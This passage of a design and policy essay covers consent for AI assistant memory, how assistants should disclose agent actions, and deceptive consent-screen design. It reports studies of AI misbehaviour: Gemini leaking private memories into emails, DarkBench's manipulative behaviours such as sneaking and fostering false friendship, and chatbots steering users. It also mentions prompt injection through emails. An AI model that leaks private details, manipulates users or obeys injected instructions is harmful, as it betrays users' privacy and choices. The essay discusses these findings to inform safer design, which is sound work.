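6. The first time the entry changes an answer, the assistant asks her to confirm: "This cake has less sugar because you told us you have diabetes. Keep remembering it?" The buttons are "Keep", "Keep, but ignore it for this cake" and "Forget". She has now seen what memory does, including a case where it gets in the way, so a "Keep" here is much better evidence of consent than her first tap. If she doesn't answer, the assistant stops using the entry and deletes it after 30 days.

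7. If the diagnosis would help with something other than food, the assistant asks first: "Use your diabetes for advice about shoes too?" The buttons are "Yes" and "No", and no answer means "no". The assistant draws no further conclusions about her health, such as what she worries about, unless she agrees to that separately.

8. She can withdraw at any time by tapping "Forget" beside the entry or typing "forget my diabetes". The assistant replies: "Deleted from memory. Your chat from 4 May still mentions it. Delete that chat too?" It then gives the date by which the last copies will be gone, which the company can promise only if it has tested its own deletion.

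A user who wants the assistant to remember her diabetes answers three questions over several weeks. A user who declines answers only one, and a user who ignores the message answers none. If three questions prove too many for people who want memory, the company should drop the comprehension check first, since they will learn the same thing from the cake.

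## Disclosing actions other than saving memories

A company has to decide which actions its assistant should ask about first, which it should report afterwards, and which it only needs to record. The assistant can wait for a user's answer before saving her diagnosis, because a delay does no harm. It can't wait for an answer before alerting a parent that a teenager may be in danger. Checking a calendar before suggesting a meeting matters so little that asking first would waste the user's time.

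### Four questions about an action

In most cases, the right disclosure for an action depends on how serious the consequence is for the user, whether she can undo it, who else learns something about her, and whether she would find out if nobody told her.

1. The assistant should ask permission beforehand if the action could do serious harm that she can't fully undo, or if it would give someone else private information about her.
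2. If neither applies, it should send a notice afterwards when the action makes a difference she would care about and she probably wouldn't work out what had happened.
3. For everything else, a log that she can open is enough.

The rule requires permission to save the diabetes diagnosis, because a saved diagnosis can do serious harm and deletion isn't reliable. The law may require more.

How serious an action is depends on the user, since a $30 purchase is trivial for one person and a week's food money for another. A company can't know which is true of a given user, so it should treat every purchase as serious until the user sets a spending limit. Discovering an action also has to include learning what caused the result, which the woman couldn't tell from the sugarless cake.

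### Estimating a user's age

ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. If the account seems to, OpenAI moves it to ChatGPT for Teens, which reduces sensitive content and limits some features. Panzer reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (2026) that the rollout began in January 2026, with the EU to follow.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals including how long the account has existed, when the person is active, how their usage changes over time, and the age they gave. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also mentions the general topics of the user's chats, probably the signal that would surprise people most.

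When a new age estimate moves an adult's account to the teen version, OpenAI emails the user and shows a prompt in ChatGPT. This is the right kind of disclosure under the four-question rule because the change matters, the user can reverse it, and she might otherwise attribute the new limits to ChatGPT's general caution. She can also look up her age category in the settings.

But OpenAI describes this notice only for users who had already been using the adult version. A beginner whose new account starts in the teen version needs the notice more than an experienced user does, because she has never seen the adult version and can't compare the two.

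To correct a wrong age estimate, a user has to send a live selfie, an identity document or both to Persona, an outside company, which deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Verification is also the way to stop further estimates, so a user who doesn't want her age guessed from her chats has to send Persona the same material.

OpenAI promised at the rollout that adults placed in the teen version by mistake would always have a fast, simple way to correct it. According to the current help page, verification isn't available on every account, though anyone moved out of the adult version can verify at any time. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. That is a reasonable priority, but it means some adults will be treated as teenagers by mistake, and they should at least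 be told.

### Switching to another model

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen another model. Later that month Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that the switch applied to individual messages and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

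If an assistant discloses a switch to another model only when asked, this does little for novices, who may not know that it has more than one model. A switch usually has little effect and reveals nothing to anyone else, but some people choose a model deliberately, and few could detect a switch from the wording of a reply. A short label would be enough: "Another model answered this message because the topic is sensitive."

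Someone in distress could read the label as a rejection, so this is one of the few cases where a less prominent notice is better. The label should sit below the reply in small type, and any crisis information should come first.

### Reading connected email

ChatGPT's memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail. A clinic's appointment reminder could therefore reveal the woman's diabetes to ChatGPT before she mentions it. A notice about a saved diagnosis would then puzzle her unless it named the email it came from. Disconnecting Gmail stops future access, but OpenAI notes that disconnecting doesn't delete past conversations that used the content.

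OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* describes settings that determine when ChatGPT asks before it reads or acts. The choices can include always asking, allowing it to read, allowing low-risk actions and, for some apps, allowing everything. Reading is safer than acting in that it changes nothing, but an assistant that has read a private email can repeat it in the next message it sends. Permission to read and permission to send therefore shouldn't be entirely separate decisions.

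An inbox also contains other people's private information. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were built for one user but came to affect others. The problems include sensitive inferences about people who don't use the assistant. If a friend emails the woman about a divorce, the friend has no settings to control what the assistant does with that information. The simplest protection is for the assistant to use the email to answer the question at hand and save nothing from it.

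### Messages and purchases by personal agents

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents, assistants that can keep working between conversations and have wide access to a user's accounts. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 and extended them in December to ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan. Each dot has its own computer. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users decide what a dot may do on its own and can set "Custom Rules". A separate check runs before a dot acts.

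OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises that dots "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once she approves. This fits the four-question rule well, since looking up the policy needs only a log entry, while contacting the shop in her name needs permission.

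In the United States, users approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. Dots can also sign in to websites with a password manager (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). A user who lets an agent sign in to her pharmacy to reorder shampoo may also be letting it see her insulin orders. The request for access should mention that, because a user who is asked only "Sign in to your pharmacy?" may think she is just approving the shampoo order.

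*OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses. This could help recipients see that an agent wrote to them, but the messages might not appear in the user's own "Sent" folder, where she would look for them. An agent with its own address therefore needs a log with the full text of every message it sends.

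The same questions about messages and purchases apply to Muse. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a Muse user also needs to know whether anything the agent reads in her accounts can affect the ads she sees.

Approval requests differ in how much information they give the user. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that shows the app and the proposed action. Depending on the action, the user can decline, allow it once, allow low-risk actions in future, or always allow it. A beginner can't know which actions OpenAI considers low-risk, so the card should give examples. It would also be better to offer "Always allow" only after she has approved the same kind of action several times. For agents that companies build in their ChatGPT workspaces, OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for enterprise and business* describes a cautious default, in which the agent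 always asks before it changes anything in a connected app.

xAI's agent, Grok Bot, carries out most actions without asking. When it does ask, the card shows the exact operation and may warn that the user can't undo it. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, text from an email or a web page doesn't count as the user's request, which matters because a stranger could write "forward this to everyone" in an email and hope that the agent obeys. If the agent started the work without the user, xAI lets the request for approval expire after about ten minutes. That is safe for purchases, since silence means no, but the agent should tell her what it left undone.

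Permission requests aren't enough on their own, partly because people tire of them. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) reports on a trial of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with 1,053 paid testers. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. These commands are harder to judge than "Buy this kettle for $40?", but the gap is still a good reason to ask rarely and to run an automated check as well.

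### What the Gemini email test measured

An agent can also reveal something private while doing a task the user did request. Jarin and colleagues tested this in their audit of five assistants. They had Gemini write and send emails from the accounts of invented people, and checked whether the messages contained personal details Gemini could only have taken from memory. They left out the other four assistants, which didn't complete the emailing task on their own.

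The study's leakage rate of 31.9% is the share of test responses in which the detail the researchers were looking for reached the outside recipient. They designed the prompts to draw out such details, so the share of ordinary emails written by Gemini that contain private information is probably much lower, though nobody has measured it.

Of the 83 details, 59 reached the recipient at least once, including a home address, an immigration status and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Official identifiers leaked at a rate of only about 10%. Gemini seems to have withheld official numbers far more reliably than medical history, so a filter for passport numbers wouldn't have protected the woman with diabetes.

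Jarin and colleagues suggest letting assistants use low-risk memories freely but requiring consent, a password or a PIN for sensitive ones. A PIN seems excessive for a dinner recipe but makes more sense when the assistant is about to send a sensitive memory outside the account.

### Sorting the actions

The table applies the four questions to actions the user didn't specifically request, assuming she has already agreed to connect her accounts.

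| Action | How serious is it? | Can she undo it? | Who else learns something? | Would she find out? | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating her age, with no change to the account | Slight | Nothing to undo | Nobody | No | Log |
| Checking her calendar before suggesting a time | Slight | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Yes, from the answer | Log |
| Comparing prices for her internet service | Slight | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Yes, if it finds a better deal | Log |
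| Switching models for one reply | Slight to moderate | She can ask again | Nobody | Hardly | Notice afterwards |
| Moving an adult to the teen version | Moderate | Yes, by verifying her age | Nobody, unless she verifies | She may see the limits but not the reason | Notice afterwards |
| Saving a diagnosis found in her email | Serious | Not reliably | Anyone who can open her account | No | Permission beforehand |
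| Sending a message in her name | Varies | No | The recipient | Perhaps, from a reply | Permission beforehand |
| Buying something | Serious until she sets a limit | Sometimes | The shop | Later, from her bank statement | Permission beforehand |
| Alerting a parent or trusted contact | Serious | No | The parent or contact | Usually, but too late | Permission in advance if possible |

A user can give permission once for a repeated action. For example, she can tell her agent to reorder cat food whenever it costs less than $30, and later orders then need only a notice. But she has to choose the limit herself, because if the company fills in $200 and she taps "Continue", she has only accepted a default.

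### Hard case: a diagnosis in a restaurant booking

Suppose the woman asks her agent to book a table for six on Friday and send the details to her colleagues. The agent has saved the fact that she has diabetes, this time with her permission. It writes to the restaurant, "One guest, Anna, has diabetes, so please suggest desserts without sugar", and copies in her five colleagues.

She asked for the booking, so a rule based only on whether she had requested the email would allow it. But she didn't ask the agent to mention her illness. That sentence tells six recipients something private, which could be serious because one of the colleagues may be her manager. She can't undo it, since a second email asking people to forget the first would only draw attention to it. She would find out only if she read the sent message or somebody mentioned it at work. The agent needs permission for that sentence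 but not for the rest of the email.

Suppose an assistant drafts an email to a restaurant and five of the user's colleagues, and a line about dessert reveals that she has diabetes. The approval card should start with "This email would tell the restaurant and five colleagues that you have diabetes" and offer two buttons, "Send without it" and "Send with it". If the card showed the whole email with an "Approve" button, she would probably check the date and the number of guests and miss the line about dessert.

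If she doesn't answer in time, the agent can send the email without the sentence, because the booking works without it and she can talk to the waiter herself. But if the allergy is a severe nut allergy, leaving it out could put her in danger, while including it still tells her colleagues something she may want to keep private. The agent could book the table without mentioning the allergy and then tell her prominently: "I haven't told the restaurant about your nut allergy. Tell only the restaurant?" This keeps the table and leaves enough time to tell the restaurant before Friday. If the dinner were in an hour, I would be less sure of any fixed rule, and the agent should phone or message her before it books.

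The software can also avoid most of these questions by withholding health memories from the part of the system that writes to other people, unless the user has allowed that use. This is more reliable than searching the finished email for sensitive phrases, because the model can't repeat a diagnosis it didn't receive. Withholding memories fails if the model gets the diagnosis from the current conversation or from her inbox, so the company still needs the approval card.

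### Safety uses of context after memory is off

OpenAI states that turning memory off doesn't disable "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations", though users may expect it to stop ChatGPT from using their earlier chats altogether. OpenAI's *Temporary chat FAQ* makes the same exception for temporary chats and says the purpose is to help ChatGPT respond more safely.

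The exception can protect people. Suppose the woman wrote last week that she takes insulin, then turned memory off, and now asks for help with a five-day fast. Fasting on insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. An assistant that ignored the earlier chat might give her a schedule with no meals. Most people in her position would probably want the assistant to use that chat.

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the exception, but its memory help page doesn't explain what counts as high-risk, which information ChatGPT can use, how long OpenAI keeps it for this purpose, or whether the user learns that the exception was used. "Limited" and "rare" are also the kind of vague words that European regulators discourage. The GDPR prohibits using health data unless an exception applies, and using it for safety needs its own exception. The one for emergencies covers only people who are unable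 to consent, and someone typing to an assistant can usually consent.

The company should also put the explanation next to the switch, for example: "Memory is off. If a chat suggests that someone is in serious danger, ChatGPT can still use your earlier chats to respond safely." When ChatGPT has used an earlier chat in this way, it can usually protect the user and disclose the use in the same sentence of its reply: "You told me last week that you take insulin, so please talk to your doctor before fasting."

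### Whether safety actions have to stay secret

There is a serious argument against announcing some safety actions. If an assistant told a user that his messages looked like plans for an attack and that reviewers were about to read them, he could delete the evidence, switch to another service or act sooner. He would also learn which phrases to avoid. Explaining age estimates carries a similar but less serious risk, because a 14-year-old who learns that late-morning use on weekdays makes an account look adult could use the assistant at those times to pass as one.

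A company can disclose a rule without disclosing each time it applies the rule. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* tells everyone that the company takes action, including revoking access, when it detects someone trying to plan or carry out violence. This doesn't tell a person planning violence when he has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, commits the company to transparency about the important rules behind that behaviour. Similarly, therapists explain at the start that they may break confidentiality if someone is in danger, and they don't need the client's agreement each time.

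Publishing the rule might also stop some people from confiding in the assistant, including people who would never have met the threshold for alerting others. But if the company hides the rule to keep people talking, it is letting them confide in the false belief that the assistant won't alert anyone. Once the first alert becomes public, users will trust the assistant less than if they had known about the rule from the beginning.

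A company can tell users about some safety actions without defeating their purpose. For example, OpenAI notifies adults when it moves their accounts to the teen version, and they still have to prove their age to leave it. A company should withhold a notice only when it would foreseeably help someone cause the harm that the action is meant to prevent, and in most cases only for as long as the danger lasts. It should also publish how often it withholds notices and let an outside reviewer check a sample of those cases, since users can't complain about actions they never hear of.

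### Hard case: a teenager who may be in danger

OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's can't read the teenager's conversations by default. In rare cases, when the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, OpenAI may notify the parents. It shares only the information that they or emergency responders need to protect the teenager.

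The company has to alert the girl's mother without the girl's permission, because a girl in crisis may refuse or not answer, and she could die while the company waits. By the four questions, an alert would otherwise need her permission beforehand, since it has serious consequences, can't be taken back, and tells her mother something very private. Acting without permission makes it more important that she knew the rule in advance. When the accounts are linked, she should read on her own screen: "Your mother can't read your chats. If we think you may be in serious danger, we may tell her, but we won't show her what you wrote." A notice that only the mother sees isn't enough.

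Mistakes are likely even with good software, because few teenagers are in such danger at any one time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 out of a million are, and that the software flags 90% of them and 1% of the others. It flags 900 teenagers who are in danger and 9,990 who aren't, so only about 8% of the flags are right. If human reviewers then confirm 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, the company sends 810 justified alerts and about 500 unjustified ones. This example shows why reviewers matter and why an alert should express concern rather than certainty.

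The alert to her mother could read: "We're worried that your daughter may be at risk of hurting herself. Please check on her now." It should also explain how to talk to her and how to reach a crisis line, but it shouldn't quote the chat. If the messages suggest that her mother is hurting her, the reviewers mustn't alert the mother and should contact emergency services or child protection instead.

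The company should normally tell the girl about the alert when it goes out and offer her immediate help, so that her mother's knock on the door doesn't take her by surprise. A reviewer could delay that message if it seemed likely to make her act before anyone reached her. Afterwards she should be able to see exactly what the company told her mother and report any mistake.

A company can get an adult's real permission in advance. While she is well, it could invite her to name a trusted contact and choose what the company may tell that person. She might pick a friend rather than her husband. The contact has to agree too, because an alert at two in the morning is a heavy responsibility. If she names nobody, the assistant should offer her a crisis line and encourage her to call someone, but it shouldn't pick a contact from her email.

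## Checking the design for deception

A company can ask permission for every serious action and still arrange the request so that almost everyone agrees. *Deceptive design*, also called *dark patterns*, is interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. A company should check its screens for deceptive design before launch, because a "yes" from someone who misread the question isn't evidence that they wanted the feature.

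### Persuasion, deception and bad design

The definition is too broad, because a good argument also leads people to choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A screen with the sentence "Memory saves you from explaining your diet every time" above two equal buttons is ordinary persuasion. The sentence would work just as well if the woman with diabetes knew exactly why the company wrote it. Deceptive design works only if she misreads the screen, overlooks something or gets tired of refusing.

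Bad design also confuses people, but the mistakes don't reliably benefit the company. In the survey experiment by Chandrashekar and colleagues, the label "Do NOT notify me" apparently led many people to refuse further surveys by accident, which would be a bad result for a company collecting email addresses. So a reviewer who finds a confusing memory screen should check which way the mistakes go. If as many people turn memory off by accident as turn it on, the screen needs clearer wording, but if nearly all the mistakes leave memory on, the reviewer should suspect deception.

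### Whether it has to be deliberate

In ordinary speech, deception is intentional. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) describes dark patterns as guiding people through "malicious interaction flows", which implies a bad motive. On this view, a designer who puts the "off" switch in the wrong menu by mistake hasn't deceived anyone. That is a fair point about blame and punishment.

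The opposing view is that only the effect counts, since the woman's diagnosis ends up in memory whether the designer was deceptive or careless. Intent is also hard to establish when a company chooses its designs by testing them. Suppose 30% of users turn memory on with one version of a screen and 50% with another, and the additional users have misread the second version. If the company measures only how many users turn memory on, it will keep the second version, although nobody there meant to mislead anyone. Chatbots raise the same problem. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), a model can learn manipulative habits in training without anyone having designed them.

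Some lawmakers have written rules that cover effects as well as motives. An American bill that Nouwens and colleagues quote would have banned interfaces with "the purpose or substantial effect" of impairing users' choices. California's privacy regulations treat intent as a factor but don't require it. An interface can count as a dark pattern there if the business knows about the effect and leaves it in place. This seems a sensible compromise, because a company should fix a misleading screen whatever caused it, and it deserves more blame if it had the evidence and did nothing.

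### Six groups of deceptive design

The most useful official classification comes from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 03/2022 on deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023) sort deceptive designs into six groups. The examples below are invented.

| Group | What the design does | Example with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Overloading | Swamps users with requests, options or information | The assistant asks about memory at the start of every chat until the user agrees |
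| Skipping | Leads users to forget or never consider data protection | Memory is already on, and setup goes straight to choosing a voice for the assistant |
| Stirring | Plays on emotions or uses visual nudges | The refusal button reads "Forget me" next to a sad face |
| Obstructing | Makes it hard to get information or manage data | Turning memory on takes one tap, and turning it off takes five screens |
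| Fickle | Uses an inconsistent or unclear layout | The switch is under "Privacy" on the phone and under "Style" on the website |
| Left in the dark | Hides information or controls, or leaves users unsure what happens | One page says that deleting a chat deletes its memories, and another says it doesn't |

According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on the use of dark patterns*, the 2022 draft covered designs that lead users into "unintended, unwilling and potentially harmful decisions" about their data, a definition that doesn't mention the designer's motives. The EDPB wrote the guidelines for social media but based them on the GDPR, which also applies to companies that run assistants, so an authority could use the same reasoning on a memory screen.

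The groups overlap, and a match isn't proof of deception. For example, asking users about memory again after a year may be a useful reminder.

### Experiments with cookie banners

The best evidence on consent screens comes from cookie banners. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) found that about 57% of the banners they sampled steered visitors towards agreeing, for example with a highlighted button or pre-ticked boxes, and 86% offered only a confirmation button that did nothing.

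The team then ran three experiments on a German e-commerce site, with 82,890 visitors between November 2018 and March 2019. In the first, 14,135 visitors saw the same "Accept" or "Decline" notice in one of six positions. 37.1% of visitors responded when the notice was at the bottom left of the screen, compared with 2.9% when it was a thin bar at the top.

The second experiment, with 36,530 visitors, varied the number of choices and the nudging. According to a summary by Nouwens and colleagues, acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were preselected. The higher figure presumably refers to people who responded to the notice, since about 85% of the site's visitors normally left within ten seconds. It also measures clicks better than agreement, because someone who presses "Submit" just to dismiss the notice is recorded as agreeing to whatever was already ticked. The third experiment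 found that technical wording and a link to the privacy policy made little difference.

Nouwens and colleagues looked for the five most common consent banner systems on the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK and analysed 680 sites that used them. Only 11.8% met three minimal conditions that the team drew from European law: visitors had to take an active step to agree, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no boxes could be ticked in advance. The team also gave 40 people a browser plugin that inserted eight banner designs into the pages they visited. Removing the refusal button from the banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and putting more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the banner blocked the website made no difference.

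Those sizes are rough because they come from 40 people. But Utz and colleagues also found that visitors agreed more often when they had two options than when they had detailed ones. A company that hides "Don't remember" behind "More options" should expect many more agreements from people who would otherwise have refused. Quantcast, a large supplier of cookie banners, reported that over 90% of users had consented, but given these experiments, it is hard to conclude much from that number.

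A fair consent screen doesn't help if the software ignores the user's answer. Nouwens and colleagues cite a study of 1,426 websites in which 12.3% registered consent before the visitor had chosen anything. A reviewer should therefore check what the assistant has stored before the user answers.

### Mild and aggressive tactics

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested stronger tactics on a broad sample of American adults. After a survey about privacy, they offered participants an invented identity-theft protection plan. One group could accept or decline. A second group saw a mild version, which offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" or "Other options", and then worded the refusal as not wanting to protect one's data. In an aggressive version, people who tried to refuse also had to sit through screens of information, each with a countdown.

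Acceptance was 11.3% for the plain offer, 25.8% for the mild version and 41.9% for the aggressive version. The aggressive version also made people angry, while the mild one caused no comparable backlash. A company that waits for complaints would therefore probably miss the mild version, even though it more than doubled acceptance.

Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild tactics. This finding is about education, not experience with assistants, but it still gives companies reason to be wary of testing their screens on their own staff, who are mostly well educated and already know what an assistant's memory is.

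In a follow-up experiment, hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were particularly effective at increasing acceptance, while messages urging people to act at once didn't increase it. So a reviewer with limited time should look for missing facts and confusing buttons before checking for urgent wording.

### How far this carries over to a conversation

A memory switch or first-use screen is similar enough to a cookie banner that the results carry over fairly directly. The exact percentages won't, because most visitors to the German site were passing through, whereas someone setting up an assistant expects to use it again and may read more carefully. They may also trust the assistant more, which would have the opposite effect.

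A regulator can take a screenshot of a banner because its text stays the same, but an assistant can write a new appeal for each user, based on what they have just told it, and mix it with good advice. In a study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them at certain points. Some participants had a separate program, shown as an animated dog, that warned them when it detected manipulation.

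Most participants (80%) flagged none of the manipulation. Without the program, they followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. When the program warned them at the moment of manipulation, this fell to 53.7%. When it also required a written answer, the figure was 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either of the others. Explaining the tricks beforehand didn't clearly help. Each group had only about 30 people, too few to reliably detect moderate differences.

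Flattery was especially hard to resist. Participants flagged it 4% of the time and followed the advice that came with it 77% of the time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a shopping study in which fewer than a quarter of people noticed that a chatbot was steering them, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. These studies concerned recommendations, not memory settings, but they give little reason to think that a label makes it fair for a company's assistant to promote memory in conversation.

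### Manipulation by the chatbot itself

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, measured how often language models behave manipulatively. They sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had three of those same models judge all the answers, with human experts reviewing the samples. The prompts covered six categories:

- *brand bias*, or favouring the developer's own products
- *user retention*, or fostering a false sense of friendship
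- *sycophancy*, or reinforcing what the user already believes
- *anthropomorphization*, or posing as a person
- *harmful generation*, or producing harmful content
- *sneaking*, or changing the meaning of a text while rewording or summarising it

On average, the judges found the behaviour in 48% of the answers. Rates for individual models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common at 79%, followed by user retention at 77%, and sycophancy was the rarest at 13%. Without harmful generation, which isn't really manipulation of the user, the average is about 47%.

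Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke these behaviours, so the 48% doesn't describe everyday chats. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, without the private instructions that companies add to their products. They also claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers, which goes beyond the evidence, because a biased answer can't show whether anyone planned it.

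Two of DarkBench's categories matter for memory. A memory entry is a short rewording of what someone wrote, so sneaking could change its meaning, for example from "I was tested for diabetes" to "has diabetes". A chatbot that poses as a friend may also get people to confide more than they would to a company. DarkBench has no category for how a chatbot answers a beginner who asks whether to turn memory on, and adding one would be useful.

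Newer benchmarks are broader. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) contains 401 examples in seven categories of harm. *CogManip* (2026) follows manipulation over many turns, because answers in a manipulative conversation can look innocent on their own. The largest is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which covers 48,540 simulated conversations with 809 measures and advises against reducing a model to one score. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe ImpactBench as extending evaluation to human outcomes, but its conclusion leaves the effects on real users to future research. Their experiment with 150 people is better evidence of those effects, though it is small.

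### Four real cases

In 2025 Google began letting Gemini use past chats, with the setting on by default. TechRadar's *Gemini is about to remember everything, unless you tell it not to* reported that users could turn it off in the settings menu, under "personal context". Google's reason was convenience. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, an essay on how companies market memory, Gaertner (2026) recalls Google's promise to users of "no more starting over from scratch". Google introduced temporary chats alongside the change. A default like this isn't deceptive in itself, and for everyday details it may be what most people want. It becomes skipping if a new user can finish setup without reading anything about memory.

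In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its personal plans whether it could train its models on their chats, which is a separate matter from memory. The company said in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that the data would help it build more capable models and detect misuse more accurately. Existing users saw a pop-up about new terms with a large "Accept" button. The toggle for training was below the button, in smaller type, and was already on. If users allowed training, Anthropic would keep their data for five years instead of 30 days.

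In Anthropic's favour, the toggle was on the same screen and its label plainly mentioned training. Users could also postpone the decision for several weeks and change the setting later. But one tap on "Accept" both agreed to the new terms and allowed training, so someone who only wanted to get back to her chat would have done both. The preselected toggle is an example of skipping, and the contrast between the big button and the small toggle is an example of stirring. Whatever Anthropic intended, the pop-up was a deceptive design under the definition based on effects, because it was likely to collect agreement from people who hadn't noticed the question. Two equal buttons, "Allow training" and "Don't allow", would have avoided the problem, though Anthropic would have collected less data.

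ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" is a milder case. OpenAI offers it so that users can control which topics ChatGPT brings up. Someone whose father has died, for example, may want to keep the chats about him without being reminded of him in every reply. The label is also literally true, and OpenAI's help page explains that the source remains. But a user could mistake the option for a delete button and not know that the source remains. OpenAI could fix this by offering to delete the source as well, right after the user taps the option.

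Marketing can mislead people before they see any screen. Gaertner traces how companies' descriptions of memory changed. In February 2024 OpenAI wrote that memory "saves you from having to repeat information". By April 2025 Microsoft's AI chief was promising that Copilot remembers "not just what you said, but who you are", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, looked forward to systems that "get to know you over your life". Gaertner objects that knowing someone is what friends do, and that friends, unlike a stored log, forget things and check whether they have understood.

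The companies are selling a real benefit, and Gaertner grants that not having to explain oneself every time is a relief. Most adults also discount slogans. The phrase "gets to know you" is ordinary persuasion on a billboard but much worse on a consent button, because that is where the user needs to learn that the company will keep written details about her.

### What the law forbids

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. It probably doesn't cover an assistant's memory screen, because the law defines an online platform as a service that shares its users' content with the public, and a private chat doesn't do that. A public gallery of users' creations inside an assistant might qualify. However, *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that Article 25 also excludes practices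 that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers. That directive applies to any company that targets consumers in the EU, so a misleading memory screen can already be illegal under it, as well as under the GDPR's conditions for consent.

Under California's Consumer Privacy Act, agreement obtained through dark patterns does not count as consent, so a company can't gain legal permission by tricking users. The rule's weakness is that California law often lets a company use data until the person objects. A company that doesn't need consent to save a detail about a user loses nothing when that consent is invalid.

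On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a wider ban in its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would forbid any business to run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Because of the word "likely", authorities wouldn't have to prove intent. The rule would cover assistants as well as platforms. For some widespread infringements, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

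The proposal also lists designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. Dolejš counts ten dark patterns on the list in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech trade article. They include making the highlighted option look like the only one and presenting refusal as the wrong choice, so it would be risky to label the refusal button on a memory screen "No, I like repeating myself". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the text treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. A user of a free assistant could therefore be protected if a memory screen misled her into staying, even though she never bought anything.

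For agents that make purchases, the proposal would require users to choose, at first use, whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds, or none. This would force a choice where a company might have preferred to set a default. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the new bans on behalf of the campaign network EDRi but argues that the package still leaves too much of the work to users. None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states had not taken positions when the proposal appeared, and the rules would apply only 12 months after they enter into force.

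### A checklist for a first-use screen

Suppose a company shows new users a screen headed "Meet the assistant that really knows you". A switch labelled "Personalised help (recommended)" is already on. Below it are a large coloured button, "Let's go!", and the word "Manage" in small grey type. "Manage" opens a second page with a button, "Keep my assistant smart", and a faint link, "No, I like repeating myself". Anyone who taps the link sees the first screen again the next day. Turning the switch off stops the assistant from using its memories, but the company still stores them.

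The corrected screen shows the question "Should this assistant remember details between chats?" with this explanation below it: "If you choose Remember, it keeps everyday details, such as how many people you cook for, and uses them in later answers. It asks you separately before keeping anything about your health. You can change this in Settings, under Memory." The buttons "Remember" and "Don't remember" are the same size and colour, and neither is preselected.

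| Question for the reviewer | Faulty screen | Corrected screen |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name what the company keeps and how it uses it? | No, only "personalised help" | Yes, with an example |
| What happens if she taps the most obvious button without reading? | Memory stays on for everything | No button stands out, and health stays out of memory either way |
| Is refusing as quick as agreeing? | No, it takes an extra page | Yes, one tap |
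| Does the wording make refusal sound foolish? | Yes | No |
| Do the same words mean the same thing everywhere? | No, "personalised help" becomes "smart" | Yes, "remember" and "Memory" throughout |
| Does "off" do what a beginner would expect? | No, the old memories remain | Yes, because turning memory off later offers two clear options: "Pause and keep" or "Delete all" |
| Does it accept "no"? | No, it asks again the next day | Yes, it doesn't ask again unless she brings it up |
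| What does the assistant answer if she asks whether to turn memory on? | "I'd love to get to know you better!" | It gives a benefit and a drawback, and leaves the choice to her |

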